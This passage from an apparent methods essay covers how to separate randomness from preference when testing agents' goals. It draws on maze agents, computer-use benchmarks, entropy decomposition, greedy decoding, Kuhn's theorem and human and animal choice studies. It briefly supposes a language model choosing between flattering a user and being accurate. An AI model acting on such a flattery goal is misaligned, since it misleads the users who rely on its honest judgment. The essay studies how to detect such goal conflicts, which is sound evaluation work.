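Researchers who collect human ratings of AI systems have given opposite advice about whether to rate more items or collect more ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that a fixed budget is best spent on more items with one rating each. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) finds that collecting as many as 100 responses per item can make a comparison of two models more reproducible. Both can be right, since the best choice depends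 on how much of the variation in ratings is within items and on what the tester wants to estimate.

### What counts as the same instance?

Software usually gets its random numbers from a formula that starts from a number called the seed. If a tester fixes the maze, the start, the network and every seed, the run repeats exactly, so every agent would count as perfectly sharp. An agent is therefore random only relative to what the tester holds fixed, and that choice determines what goes into s and what goes into τ.

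A language model that always picks the first of two options in the prompt can look predictable or evenly split, depending on what counts as the instance. If the instance is the exact prompt, the model makes the same choice on every run, and swapping the options creates a new instance with the opposite result. If the instance is the question and the tester shuffles the options before each run, the model splits 50–50 and looks like an agent that weighs the options equally. Changes in wording can also count either as new instances or as re-runs of the same one, as can changes in an environment seed that determines, for example, how other characters in a game move.

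The three readings are about the policy, so a test of them should change only the sampling seed between runs and hold fixed the environment seed and everything the agent observes at the start. Wording and option order are then part of the instance. Someone deploying the agent may prefer to let them vary, because users will phrase the same request in many ways.

Two shortcuts make an agent's switch look sharper than it is. One is reusing the same sampling seed for a whole sweep. When a single draw settles the choice, the sampler in effect compares one random number with the probability of choosing the corner. If that number stays the same while the probability rises, the choice flips exactly once, even if the agent's threshold is very soft. The other is setting the temperature to 0, which tests a different policy because the model then always takes its most likely token. Wang points out that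 averaging over runs leaves the expected score unchanged, but lowering the temperature changes it.

### Sources of variation in computer-use agents

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these sources in agents that operate a desktop computer by clicking and typing. Their tasks come from OSWorld, a benchmark of 361 everyday jobs such as editing a slide. An agent based on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% on all ten.

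The first experiment removed the randomness in sampling for three smaller models by setting the temperature to 0 and making the computation independent of the server's other requests. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen. All three models still solved some tasks on one run and failed them on another. Since sampling was no longer random, something on the screen had presumably differed between runs.

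They then tested three larger models with other changes. One change was cosmetic and gave two of the three runs a different wallpaper, cursor size, dock position, icon set or time zone. Another was to rewrite ambiguous instructions. For example, "Make Times New Roman the default Font" could refer to the open document or to all future ones, and the automatic checker accepted only the second. Finally, they kept the clearer instructions and gave the agent a plan based on its earlier attempts at the task. The table shows the share of tasks solved in all three runs, before and after each change.

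| Change | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic differences between runs | 45.4% → 41.6% | 61.2% → 55.7% | 35.7% → 35.5% |
| Clearer instructions | 45.4% → 57.6% | 61.2% → 67.3% | 35.7% → 38.2% |
| Plan from earlier attempts | 57.6% → 61.8% | 67.3% → 63.2% | 38.2% → 43.5% |

The researchers conclude that ambiguity and varying plans both matter, and that removing randomness from sampling isn't enough. The design is a good model for tests of goals because it changes one item on the list at a time. But its measure mixes ability with consistency, because an agent that gets better at a task will also solve it three times in a row more often. With clearer instructions, GPT-5's success rate on a single run rose from 57.6% to 68.1%, while the gap between that rate and its rate of three straight successes shrank only from 12.2 to 10.5 points. Most of the improvement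 was therefore in ability, which the decomposition would have separated from consistency.

### Asking people the same question three times

People also give different answers to the same question, and economists have long disagreed about why. People's preferences may fluctuate, they may make mistakes, or they may want to vary their answers. Agranov and Ortoleva tested these explanations in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2015, final version 2017) by having 80 students choose between pairs of lotteries. Each lottery paid one of four amounts with equal probability. Only one randomly chosen round was paid, so students gained nothing by spreading their choices over several rounds.

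In the first part, the repeats of each question were far apart and nobody mentioned them, and 90% of the students changed their choice on a repeated question at least once. In a later part, the same question came three times in a row and the instructions said so in advance, but 71% still changed their choice at least once.

The timing suggests the students weren't reconsidering. On the questions where they tended to vary, the first of three answers in a row took a median of 7 seconds and the next two only 2 seconds each, about as long as it takes to move the mouse and click. In a questionnaire afterwards, 79% of those who had varied their answers in this part said they had done so on purpose, mostly to hedge. In some rounds, the students could also pay a small fee to let a simulated coin decide, and 29% did so at least once.

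The variation was almost entirely on "hard" questions, where neither lottery was clearly better. Closer values did not always mean more variation. In one pair, the lotteries differed by only half a token on average (a token was worth five cents), but one could never pay less than the other, and 6% of the students varied their answers when the repeats were far apart. On the hard questions, with differences of up to 7.25 tokens, between 39% and 51% did. An agent's choices could also be predictable when two goals are nearly equal in value and random when they are further apart, so the swept factor and the amount of chance need to be measured separately.

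In a follow-up, *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2023) kept one option in a question fixed, changed the other from row to row, and let people choose to randomize in each row. When the choice was between a sure amount and an even chance of $20 or nothing, people on average wanted to randomize for every sure amount from $5.30 to $12, according to Agranov and Ortoleva's (2022) overview, *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*. So one person's choice curve can change gradually over a wide range without averaging over people or questions.

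Researchers still dispute how much of this is deliberate. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that their original data cannot rule out preferences that change even between consecutive questions, and in the overview they describe deliberate randomizing as one cause alongside changing preferences and mistakes. Adeney designed an experiment in *Motivating Mixtures* to separate these explanations and found that noisy choice accounted for most of the mixing, while actual preferences for a mixture accounted for only a small part.

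Repeats in a row could help answer this question only because the students remembered their previous answers. When an agent starts each run afresh, the runs are independent and there is nothing to hedge against. But if a language model gets the same question three times within one conversation, the second prompt contains the first question and answer, so it is a new instance by the definition used here.

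### Weighing or mixture?

Re-running the same instance can confirm or rule out the averaging reading, but it can't show whether the mouse weighs the goals or commits to one of them at the start of each run. Suppose the mouse goes to the corner in 7 of 10 runs of one maze. The number of corner runs has the same distribution under both of the other readings, so a thousand more runs would only make the 70% estimate more precise.

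The evidence has to come from inside the runs. Lee examined 515 pairs of model and task in which some runs succeeded and others failed. These data concern success rather than a choice between goals, but they raise the same problem, because a failed run could have gone wrong at the start or drifted off later. Lee compared the tools each run used with those used by a majority of the successful runs. By this measure, successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task were indistinguishable through the first half, and they differed clearly only by the three-quarter mark.

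## What does policy entropy add?

A run also contains the probabilities from which the agent draws each action. When the mouse stands where the paths to the cheese and the corner split, one pass through the network gives a probability for every move. A tester who can read these probabilities can see, without running the maze, that the mouse has a 70% chance of heading for the corner.

Policy entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. For actions with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

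H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

and the unit is the bit. Entropy is zero when one action is certain and highest when all actions are equally likely. A choice between two paths has an entropy of 1 bit at 50–50, 0.47 bits at 90–10 and 0.08 bits at 99–1. (Papers on reinforcement learning often use natural logarithms, which give the result in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.)

With only two paths, policy entropy adds no information beyond the probability of taking each path, and it doesn't show which path is more likely. But it works for any number of actions, and we can split it exactly into parts with different causes.

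Reading the probabilities directly also avoids a bias. Entropy calculated from the observed shares in repeated runs is too low on average, as is the obvious estimate of p(1 − p). *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) points out that this error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of runs. If the mouse in effect tosses a fair coin, the true entropy is 1 bit. Two runs give an estimate of 0 bits half the time and 1 bit the other half, so the average estimate is 0.5 bits. With ten runs, the average is 0.92 bits.

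### Splitting the entropy

Suppose a tester reads the mouse's probabilities in many mazes, all with the cheese at the same distance, and averages them. The averaged policy has an entropy of its own, and

entropy of the averaged policy = average entropy within a maze + mutual information between maze and action

The mutual information is the average number of bits by which knowing the maze reduces uncertainty about the action. It is zero if the action probabilities are the same in every maze, and *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) notes that it is never negative.

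If the probability of heading for the corner is 0.9 in half the mazes and 0.1 in the other half, the average is 0.5 and the averaged policy has an entropy of 1 bit. Within each maze, the entropy is 0.47 bits. The other 0.53 bits are mutual information between maze and choice, so slightly more than half of the apparent randomness comes from differences between mazes.

Machine-learning researchers mostly use this formula to separate two kinds of uncertainty when they average several networks' predictions for one input. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), the average entropy measures randomness in the outcome itself, and the mutual information measures uncertainty about which network is right. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) questions in its subtitle whether these measures are appropriate, but it calls the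 split itself "a trivial result from information theory". The mouse has only one network, and the mazes take the place of the several networks.

Each of the three agents from the tile example has an averaged entropy of 1 bit at its switch point. This entropy is all chance within mazes for the agent with s = 5 and τ = 0, and all mutual information for the agent with s = 0 and τ = 5. The agent with s = 3 and τ = 4 has 0.62 bits of chance and 0.38 bits of mutual information. Chance makes up 62% of its entropy but 56% of the variance in its outcomes, because the two measures weight probabilities differently.

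### Entropy as the cheese moves

A tester can also stay in one maze, move the cheese past the threshold and record the entropy at the fork. The height of the entropy peak doesn't help choose between the interpretations, because any continuous curve from 0% to 100% passes through 50%, where the entropy is 1 bit, however steep the curve is.

The width of the entropy peak helps distinguish the two readings. With the normal curves of the tile example, the entropy is above half a bit within about 1.2 × s tiles of the threshold. On the weighing reading, an agent with s = 5 therefore has a broad peak, about 12 tiles wide. On the averaging reading, the peak is so narrow that most of the tested distances will miss it, and the entropy on both sides is close to zero.

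The mixture reading's prediction depends on when the agent commits. If it commits at the fork, the hump in entropy is as broad as on the weighing reading. If it commits earlier and somehow retains the choice, entropy at the fork is low in every run, even though runs of the same maze go different ways.

Low entropy at the fork is therefore strong evidence for the averaging reading only if the agent has no memory. The maze network has none, so the same view of the same maze always gives the same probabilities. A language model's earlier output serves as memory. Once the model has stated a decision at the start of an answer, the later tokens can be almost certain, with all the randomness in the earlier ones.

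### Where the randomness comes from

In ordinary reinforcement learning, some deterministic policy is always optimal if the agent can observe everything relevant. Designers often reward randomness anyway, because an agent that tries different actions during training is more likely to discover good ones.

Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, study agents that maximize their reward plus α times their policy entropy, added up over all steps. The number α sets how much entropy is worth compared with reward. They prove that the best policy is then

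π(a | s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a) / α)

where Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect after taking action a in state s, plus α times the entropy of its later choices. This is a softmax or Boltzmann policy, which *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (2017) presents as the counterpart of always taking the action with the highest Q. A large α makes the policy more random and a small one makes it more deterministic. Equally good actions get equal probabilities, whereas an ordinary agent may settle on one of them arbitrarily, as *Soft Q Network* (2019) explains.

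For a mouse with one action for each path, the formula becomes

P(corner) = σ((Q_corner − Q_cheese) / α)

with the same logistic function σ that Brown and Young fitted to their agents. Suppose the difference in Q is zero when the cheese is 20 tiles away and grows by 0.1 with each further tile. With α = 0.1, the mouse goes to the corner 73% of the time at 21 tiles. With α = 0.5, it reaches 73% only at 25 tiles. The rate at which the cheese loses its pull is the same in both cases, but the second curve is five times flatter.

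So we can't tell from the slope how strongly an agent is drawn to its goals unless we know α. Haarnoja and colleagues note that 1/α can be absorbed into the reward as a multiplier, so doubling every reward has the same effect on the policy as halving α. The switch point is less sensitive to α, but α can still move it because Q includes the entropy of later choices. A path with many choices ahead gains value as α rises.

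Many agents are trained with a simpler procedure, PPO, a widely used algorithm that usually adds a small bonus for entropy at each step but doesn't reward the agent for reaching states where it will have more choices later. The softmax formula is then only a guide, since the network's scores for the actions need not equal Q/α. But Keshari (2026), who trained PPO agents on eight video games with a bonus coefficient of 0.01, notes in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* that the bonus keeps entropy elevated by design.

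Temperature is a similar control that the tester can change after training. The software divides the network's scores by the temperature T before converting them into probabilities. With two options, halving T doubles the slope of the instance curve and leaves its threshold unchanged. A developer can therefore make a language model's choices look more or less firm by adjusting the default temperature, without changing the model.

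Randomness can also be a sensible response to an unfamiliar situation. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, consider an agent that must keep guessing an image's label until it is right. If it has no memory of its earlier guesses, its best policy is to choose each label with a probability proportional to the square root of that label's chance of being correct. If one label has a 90% chance and the other 10%, the agent should pick the likelier one only 75% of the time. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that an ideal maze agent might also act deterministically in mazes like those from training and more randomly in unfamiliar ones.

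High entropy at a fork can mean that two goals are evenly matched or that the network navigates the maze poorly. Moving the cheese helps distinguish these explanations. If the goals are competing, entropy should peak at the threshold and fall on both sides. If the network navigates the maze poorly, entropy may stay high wherever the cheese is.

### Always taking the likeliest action

At a temperature of zero, the agent always takes its most probable action, which is called greedy play. At a single fork between two paths, the greedy mouse goes to the corner whenever P(corner) is above 50%, which happens once λ passes the threshold θᵢ. Each soft instance curve therefore becomes a step at θᵢ.

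The greedy population curve therefore has width τ, while the curve sampled from the policy as trained has width √(s² + τ²). If the sampled width is 5 tiles and the greedy width is 4, then s = √(5² − 4²) = 3 tiles. This comparison requires no repeated runs, because greedy play gives the same result every time.

Intermediate temperatures provide a check. If the instance curves are logistic, temperature T multiplies s by T and leaves τ unchanged, so the width should be √(s²T² + τ²). The table gives the predicted widths in tiles for the three agents.

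| Agent | T = 0 (greedy) | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 5, τ = 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
| s = 3, τ = 4 | 4 | 4.3 | 5 | 7.2 |
| s = 0, τ = 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Subtraction works poorly when s is small. If the sampled width is 5.0 tiles and the greedy width is 4.9, each with an error of 0.1, then s could be anything from 0 to about 1.7. In that case it is better to check directly how close the probabilities at the fork are to 0 or 1.

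The method also works only when there is a single decision. Suppose the mouse passes three forks on the way to the cheese and has a 70% chance of taking the correct turn at each. It reaches the cheese in about 34% of sampled runs (0.7³ ≈ 0.34) but in every greedy run. The sampled and greedy policies then have different thresholds as well as different slopes.

### Greedy agents that get stuck

Over a whole episode, greedy play can also fail to reach either goal. Keshari tested the same trained networks with both greedy and sampled play on new levels of each game. In Miner, sampled play scored an average of 5.93 and greedy play 0.60, below the 1.17 of an agent that pressed buttons at random. All six Miner networks did better than random play when sampling and worse when greedy. In FruitBot, however, greedy play scored higher than sampled play, 25.79 to 22.89.

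A plausible cause, which Keshari did not isolate, is that a greedy agent repeats a failing sequence of moves that a random move would eventually break. Ghosh and colleagues trained an image-guessing agent that behaved this way. If its first guess was wrong, it repeated that guess at every later step.

Language models get stuck as well. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave competition mathematics problems to models that reason at length before answering. They counted a response as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose outputs it had learned from, looped in 4%. The smaller model's rate was 51% on hard problems and 13% on easy ones. Raising the temperature mostly removed the loops, but the smaller model's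 responses remained longer than the larger model's.

Dropping the stuck runs can bias the greedy curve. Loops may well be most common near the threshold, where the mouse takes one step toward the cheese, then finds the corner slightly more attractive and turns back. Dropping those mazes removes the closest choices, which makes the greedy curve too steep. The tester then underestimates τ and overestimates s.

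*Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs* (2022) reports results for a greedy policy that avoids cycles by keeping track of visited states and taking the best action that leads to a new one. This adds no noise, which would blur the results, but it gives the agent a memory that it didn't have in training. For a conflict test, it is simpler to place the mouse at the fork and look at that one decision. Mini and colleagues use the most probable action at the decision square in this way to test whether altering the network's internal activity changes its choice. This measure misses any change that doesn't cross 50%, such as a rise from 55% to 95%, so the probabilities are worth recording too.

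### Several labels for one move

An agent's list of actions may contain duplicates. ProcGen, the game collection that Keshari used, includes the mouse maze and has 15 action labels in every game. In the maze, three labels move the mouse left, three move it right, one moves it up, one moves it down, and the remaining seven do nothing. A mouse that is certain to go right still has an entropy of 1.58 bits if it spreads its probability evenly over the three labels for right.

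Keshari found that between 32% and 66% of the entropy, depending on the game, came from choosing among labels with identical effects. Using total entropy to judge whether training had worked would have flagged six of the eight games as doubtful, under cutoffs that Keshari chose for illustration. Miner was one of them, although its sampled policy scored five times as much as random play.

Duplicate actions can also change the policy itself. In *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021) give an example with three actions, two of which lead to the same next state. An agent that maximizes the entropy of its actions picks each a third of the time, so it reaches the shared state twice as often as the other one. They propose rewarding the entropy of the next state instead, which in a deterministic environment amounts to merging the redundant actions.

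The same thing can happen at a fork. Suppose the corner path starts to the right, which has three labels, and the cheese path starts upward, which has one. When the Q values are equal, the softmax formula gives the corner three times the probability of the cheese. The two paths become equally likely only when the cheese's Q value is higher by α × ln 3, or about 1.1α. In the example where the difference in Q grows by 0.1 per tile, this moves the threshold by about 1.1 tiles when α = 0.1 and 5.5 tiles when α = 0.5. In mazes where the cheese path goes right and the corner path goes up, the threshold moves the other way. Label counts can therefore add to the spread of thresholds, τ, for reasons unrelated to the goals.

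Greedy play over raw labels makes the problem worse, because it picks the most probable single label even when the labels for another move have a higher total probability. When Keshari summed the probabilities of equivalent labels before picking the most probable move, the choice changed on 38% of steps in Miner, 61% in CoinRun and 73% in Heist. Scores in Miner and Heist remained below random play, so split labels don't explain why greedy play failed there. But a greedy curve based on raw labels could easily put the thresholds in the wrong places.

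### One choice among many steps

Entropy averaged over a whole episode is a poor measure of the conflict between goals, because most steps involve no conflict. For example, two mice might each make 40 moves, with one of those moves at a fork. The first mouse has 0.02 bits of entropy at each ordinary step and a full bit at the fork, for an average of 0.045 bits. The second has 0.05 bits at each ordinary step and none at the fork, for an average of 0.049 bits. The second mouse looks slightly more random on average, even though its choice of goal is certain.

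Language models have the same uneven pattern. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) finds that only a minority of tokens in a model's reasoning have high entropy, and calls them "forking tokens" because they often lead to different continuations. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) reports that the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contribute almost nothing to total entropy. Average entropy in these models is a rough count of transition words, not a measure of how open any one decision was.

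Picking out the tokens with the highest entropy doesn't solve the problem either. In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025), most tokens used to plan the solution had high entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens were used for planning. Many of the others reflected variations in phrasing or calculation. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) describes a high-entropy position where the model could write either "company" or "company's" with practically no effect on what follows.

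That work proposes a direct test in which the researcher substitutes one candidate token for another at each high-entropy position, lets the model continue, and checks whether the substitution makes a difference. In a conflict test, the researcher would check whether the finished answer serves a different goal.

### Grouping by goal

The remedy for both duplicate labels and varied wording is to add up the probabilities of all actions that serve the same goal before calculating the entropy or taking the most likely option. This table shows a hypothetical mouse at a fork where the corner path goes right and the cheese path goes up.

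| Move | Labels | Total probability | Likeliest single label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, toward the corner | 3 | 45% | 20% |
| Up, toward the cheese | 1 | 30% | 30% |
| Stay | 7 | 20% | 3% |
| Left or down | 4 | 5% | 1% |

The entropy over all 15 labels is about 3.1 bits, out of a possible 3.9. The most likely label is up, so a greedy mouse would go to the cheese, but a mouse that samples its actions is more likely to take the corner path. Staying put doesn't affect which path it takes, because a network without memory outputs the same probabilities at the next step. If we also ignore the small chance of turning back, the mouse takes the corner path with probability 45/(45 + 30), or 60%. Grouping the labels by goal gives an entropy of 0.97 bits, and a greedy choice between the two groups would favor the corner.

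Actions in the same group don't need to have the same effect. Pipis and colleagues trained small models on a puzzle in which each example started at a central point and followed one of several branches. The paths in the training data made progress 70% of the time and went back to the start 30% of the time. If there are five branches and the model can't learn which is correct, it ideally gives each branch a probability of 14% and going back 30%. Greedy play, which always takes the most likely action, then goes back every time and loops, even though the model puts 70% of its probability on moving forward. Grouping the five branches as attempts at progress reveals this preference, which can't be seen from the most likely action alone.

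For text, the closest established method is semantic entropy. As *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes it, the researcher samples several answers to a question, uses a second model to group those that imply each other, and calculates the entropy over the groups. This removes differences in wording, but the groups can still be too narrow for testing conflict between goals. Suppose the candidate goals are to flatter the user and to be accurate. "This essay is brilliant" and "I wouldn't change a word" have different meanings, but both flatter the user. The researcher therefore needs to write a rule for assigning answers to goals before seeing the results, with a separate group for answers that serve neither goal.

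This grouping is simple when the choice is a single labeled token, because one pass through the model still gives the probability of each goal. But when the choice takes a paragraph to express, there are too many possible answers to add up their probabilities, so the tester has to sample complete answers and sort them, which brings back the downward bias in estimated entropy. Using the same number of samples for every prompt makes comparisons fairer, but it doesn't make the estimates correct.

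## Does the agent choose once per episode or at every step?

When repeated runs of one maze end at both goals, the weighing and mixture readings are both still possible. They differ in when chance affects the choice, so telling them apart requires evidence of what happens during a run or inside the agent.

### Random plans and random moves

Game theorists distinguish two ways of acting at random. A player with a mixed strategy randomly picks a plan at the start, with a move for every situation that could come up, and then follows it. A player with a behavior strategy makes a new random choice at each decision.

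In 1953 Harold Kuhn proved that mixed and behavior strategies are equivalent for a player with perfect recall, meaning one that never forgets its own earlier moves or observations. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) states that for every mixed strategy, some behavior strategy gives each possible ending of the game the same probability as the mixed strategy does.

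The construction is simple. Suppose a maze has two forks, and the paths from the first fork rejoin before the second. One agent draws a plan at the start: right at both forks with probability 50%, right then left with 20%, and left at both with 30%. A second agent has no plan. It goes right at the first fork with probability 70%. If it went right there, it goes right again with probability 50/70, or about 71%. If it went left, it always goes left again. The two agents take each route equally often. In general, the probability of making move a after the history h is

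(total probability of the plans that fit h and then choose a) / (total probability of the plans that fit h)

The conversion also works in the other direction. An agent that randomizes step by step could make all its draws in advance, one for every history it might encounter, and the resulting list would be a plan.

The second agent must remember its first turn. If it forgot, it would have to use the same odds at the second fork whichever way it had turned first. Odds of 50–50 would give the correct overall share of right turns there, but the agent would go left and then right in 15% of runs, a route that none of the plans include. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025) states the theorem as an "if and only if", so the equivalence holds for all mixed strategies only when the player has perfect recall.

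A tester who sees only the moves of an agent with perfect recall therefore can't tell whether it picked a plan at random at the start or chose at random at each step. More runs don't help. Changing the maze during a run doesn't help either, because the equivalence holds whatever the other players do, and a tester who moves the cheese or closes a path is in effect another player.

The tester can see whether the moves in a run are consistent with a single goal. The mixture reading predicts that the agent will turn toward the corner at every fork in some runs and toward the cheese at every fork in others, rather than often switching between them within a run. The theorem only prevents the tester from telling when the goal was randomly drawn. If every run starts with the same ten squares of corridor, the agent behaves identically whether its goal is drawn at the start or the end of the corridor.

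### Small biases that look like commitment

Even the moves can be misleading if the tester records only where each run ends. Suppose the mouse stands in a long corridor with one goal d steps to the left and the other d steps to the right. At every step it moves toward the favored goal with probability p and away from it with probability 1 − p, regardless of what it did before. The probability that it reaches the favored goal first is

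P = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d)

This follows from pairing each path that ends at the favored goal with its mirror image, which takes every step in the opposite direction and ends at the other goal. The original path has d more steps toward the favored goal than away from it, so it is (p/(1 − p))^d times as probable as its mirror image. This ratio is the same for every pair, so it is also the ratio between the total probabilities of the two endings.

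With p = 55%, the mouse reaches the favored goal 73% of the time when d is 5 and 98% of the time when d is 20. At the longer distance, two runs end at the same goal about 96% of the time. A tester who saw only where the runs ended would conclude that this maze has a repeatable outcome, although the mouse chooses almost at random at every step.

The effect also makes instance curves steeper. Taking logarithms of the odds gives

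ln(P/(1 − P)) = d × ln(p/(1 − p))

so if the log-odds of a single step change steadily with λ, the log-odds of the ending change d times as fast. A soft preference at each step can thus produce a sharp threshold for the run as a whole.

At p = 55%, the mouse takes about 23 steps on average to reach a goal 5 steps away, and about 193 to reach one 20 steps away. A mouse that was committed to a goal and able to navigate would go straight there.

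### Strong preferences that look like indecision

The opposite happens when the mouse can't undo its mistakes. If a goal requires 20 correct moves in a row and the mouse makes each one with probability 95%, it reaches the goal on the first try only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). The last row of this table shows such a chain, and the other rows show the corridor.

| Probability of the favored move | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
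|---|---|---|---|
| 52%, mistakes can be undone | 60% | 69% | 83% |
| 55%, mistakes can be undone | 73% | 88% | 98% |
| 60%, mistakes can be undone | 88% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 95%, one mistake ends the attempt | 77% | 60% | 36% |

The last row matters for any experiment that varies distance. If every extra tile adds another chance to go wrong, the share of runs that end at the cheese falls gradually with distance, even if the mouse's preference for the cheese is as strong at 20 tiles as at 5. An agent that commits to the cheese in every run but navigates imperfectly would also have a graded curve. It would need to get each move right about 96.6% of the time to succeed in at least half of its runs at 20 steps.

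Unless testers know which mistakes the agent could correct, they can infer little from the outcome of a long run about how strong the preference was at any one step. Recording where each failed run left the path can help explain the failure, since wrong turns toward the other goal suggest competition between goals and wrong turns into dead ends suggest poor navigation.

### Where can an agent store a commitment?

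A commitment that lasts for a whole episode has to be stored somewhere. The maze network has no memory, so an earlier choice can affect later steps only through the network's current input, which changes mainly with the mouse's position. The mouse may choose at random at the fork, but after one step down a path the input is different, and the mouse may then have a 99% chance of continuing.

Position can have this effect without any change in preference. In the corridor with d = 5 and p = 50%, a mouse that happens to get three steps closer to one goal will reach that goal first in 80% of runs, because it has less distance left to cover.

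A language model can store a commitment in its transcript, which is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. The model's computation at each token depends only on the transcript up to that point, and the only randomness is in sampling the token. If two runs of the same prompt have produced the same text so far, the model has the same probabilities in both, so it can't have committed to flattery in one and accuracy in the other. For example, if a user tells a model to pick a number silently and reply only "done", either the prompt already determines the number or the model hasn't picked one.

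The commitment can be implicit. A slightly warmer opening sentence could make flattery much more likely in the rest of the answer, without any plain statement such as "I'll be honest here". If the developer hides the model's reasoning, an outside tester sees only part of the memory.

Both kinds of agent follow behavior strategies because their software draws each action or token from probabilities computed at that moment. They have no hidden plan unless a designer has added one, for instance by having the software draw a random goal at the start and feed it to the network. For most agents, the useful question is how early in a run the random draws determine its outcome.

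### Tests within a run

One way to tell is to track entropy, which measures how spread out the action probabilities are, at each step of the episode. A mouse that commits at the fork might have 1 bit of entropy there and almost none at later forks. The mouse in the corridor with p = 55% has 0.99 bits at every step. Entropy is informative only at steps where the mouse could still turn toward the other goal.

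Tracking the probability of each ending is more direct. The tester stops a run at some step, continues it many times from there with new sampling seeds, and counts how many continuations end at the corner. Repeating this at several steps shows how the probability changes during the run. It jumps to nearly 0 or 1 early and stays there if the agent has committed to a choice, but drifts if the agent keeps weighing its options. Twenty continuations per step give a standard error of up to 11 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a jump but not a small shift. With a language model, the tester can cut off the transcript after a given sentence and sample the rest again.

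Restarting an episode from the middle can also show where the agent stores the commitment. The tester returns the agent to the same point twice, once with its memory intact and once with it erased. A related test brings the agent to the same point by different routes. If the agent is equally likely to go on to the corner whichever route it took, its earlier behavior affects the choice only through the position it reached.

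| How the agent chooses | Restart with memory kept | Restart with memory erased | Arrival by another route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits early and remembers the choice | Runs agree | Runs split | Can change the ending |
| Commits early through its position | Runs agree | Runs agree | Makes no difference |
| Draws again at every step | Runs split | Runs split | Makes no difference |

The restart point should leave both goals within easy reach, because an agent that restarts close to the corner will nearly always end up there, even if it draws again at every step.

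These tests can mislead. An agent with no memory of how it got to the middle of a maze may be in a situation it never met in training, so a split could reflect confusion. Memory also holds facts about the maze. A mouse that remembers a dead end will avoid it, so its route will affect where it ends up even if it has no fixed goal. The routes should therefore give the agent the same facts. With a language model, the tester can delete or reverse only the sentence in which the model announced its choice and leave the facts in place. If the continuations then split again, the commitment was probably stored in that sentence.

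A tester can also tell the two kinds of agent apart by copying an agent's complete memory. Kuhn's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns only what a player does in the game. If the tester copies each agent's memory halfway along the ten squares of corridor before the fork and continues from each copy a hundred times, the agent that drew its goal at the start ends at the same goal every time, while the agent that draws at the fork ends at different goals in different runs.

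### Strategies that last for many trials

Neuroscientists can't copy an animal's memory and restart it, so they must infer hidden commitments from its recorded behavior. Ashwood and colleagues did this for mice with a hidden Markov model, which assumes that the animal is always in one of a few states that the observer can't see. Each state has its own logistic formula that gives the probability of choosing the right side based on the stimulus, a constant preference for one side, the previous choice and the side of the previous stimulus. A table gives the probabilities of moving between states from one trial to the next. Fitting the model means finding the formulas and table that make the observed sequence of choices most probable.

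If an animal stays in its current state with probability a on each trial, it stays for 1/(1 − a) trials on average. Across the 37 mice, the median stay was 24 trials in the attentive state and 12 or 13 in the two biased ones. If the mice instead lapsed independently on each trial, as the older account holds, a lapse rate of 20% would give an average stay of only 1.25 trials in the inattentive state. The mice also switched states at least once in 83% of sessions, which had 90 trials each, so the states didn't simply reflect good and bad days.

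A mouse whose attention rose and fell gradually would also make its errors in clusters, and a three-state model might just divide that drift into segments. Ashwood and colleagues therefore compared their model with one that uses a single formula whose weights drift continuously. The three-state model predicted held-out choices better for every mouse. In simulations, the discrete model did better when the data came from discrete states, and the two models did about equally well when the data came from a drifting process. We would therefore not expect drift, at least of the kind they simulated, to give the discrete model a clear advantage.

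Evidence other than the choices also supports these states. Response times, which the model never used, differed between the attentive and biased states in all 37 mice. Mohammadi, Pillow and colleagues (2026), in *Strategy-dependent causal relationships between large-scale cortical activity and perceptual decisions*, found three similar states in mice doing another task. Briefly switching off parts of the cortex tended to increase the preference for one side when the mice were attentive and to reduce it when they were already biased. A state that predicts the effect of an intervention is more likely to be real than one that only improves the model's fit.

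If an agent starts every episode afresh, this method could work only within a long episode that contains many choices between the goals. Each choice would then count as a trial.

### Do neurons step or ramp?

Researchers have long disputed how monkeys commit to a choice within a single decision. The monkeys watch a cloud of moving dots and report its overall direction with an eye movement. During the decision, the average firing rate of many cortical neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) gradually rises or falls. Researchers widely took this ramp as a sign that the neurons accumulate evidence until they reach a threshold.

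Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015), in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, pointed out that if a neuron's firing rate jumps once per trial, at a different moment each time, the average over trials is also a ramp. The arithmetic is the same as in the mazes, with the moment of the jump in place of the threshold.

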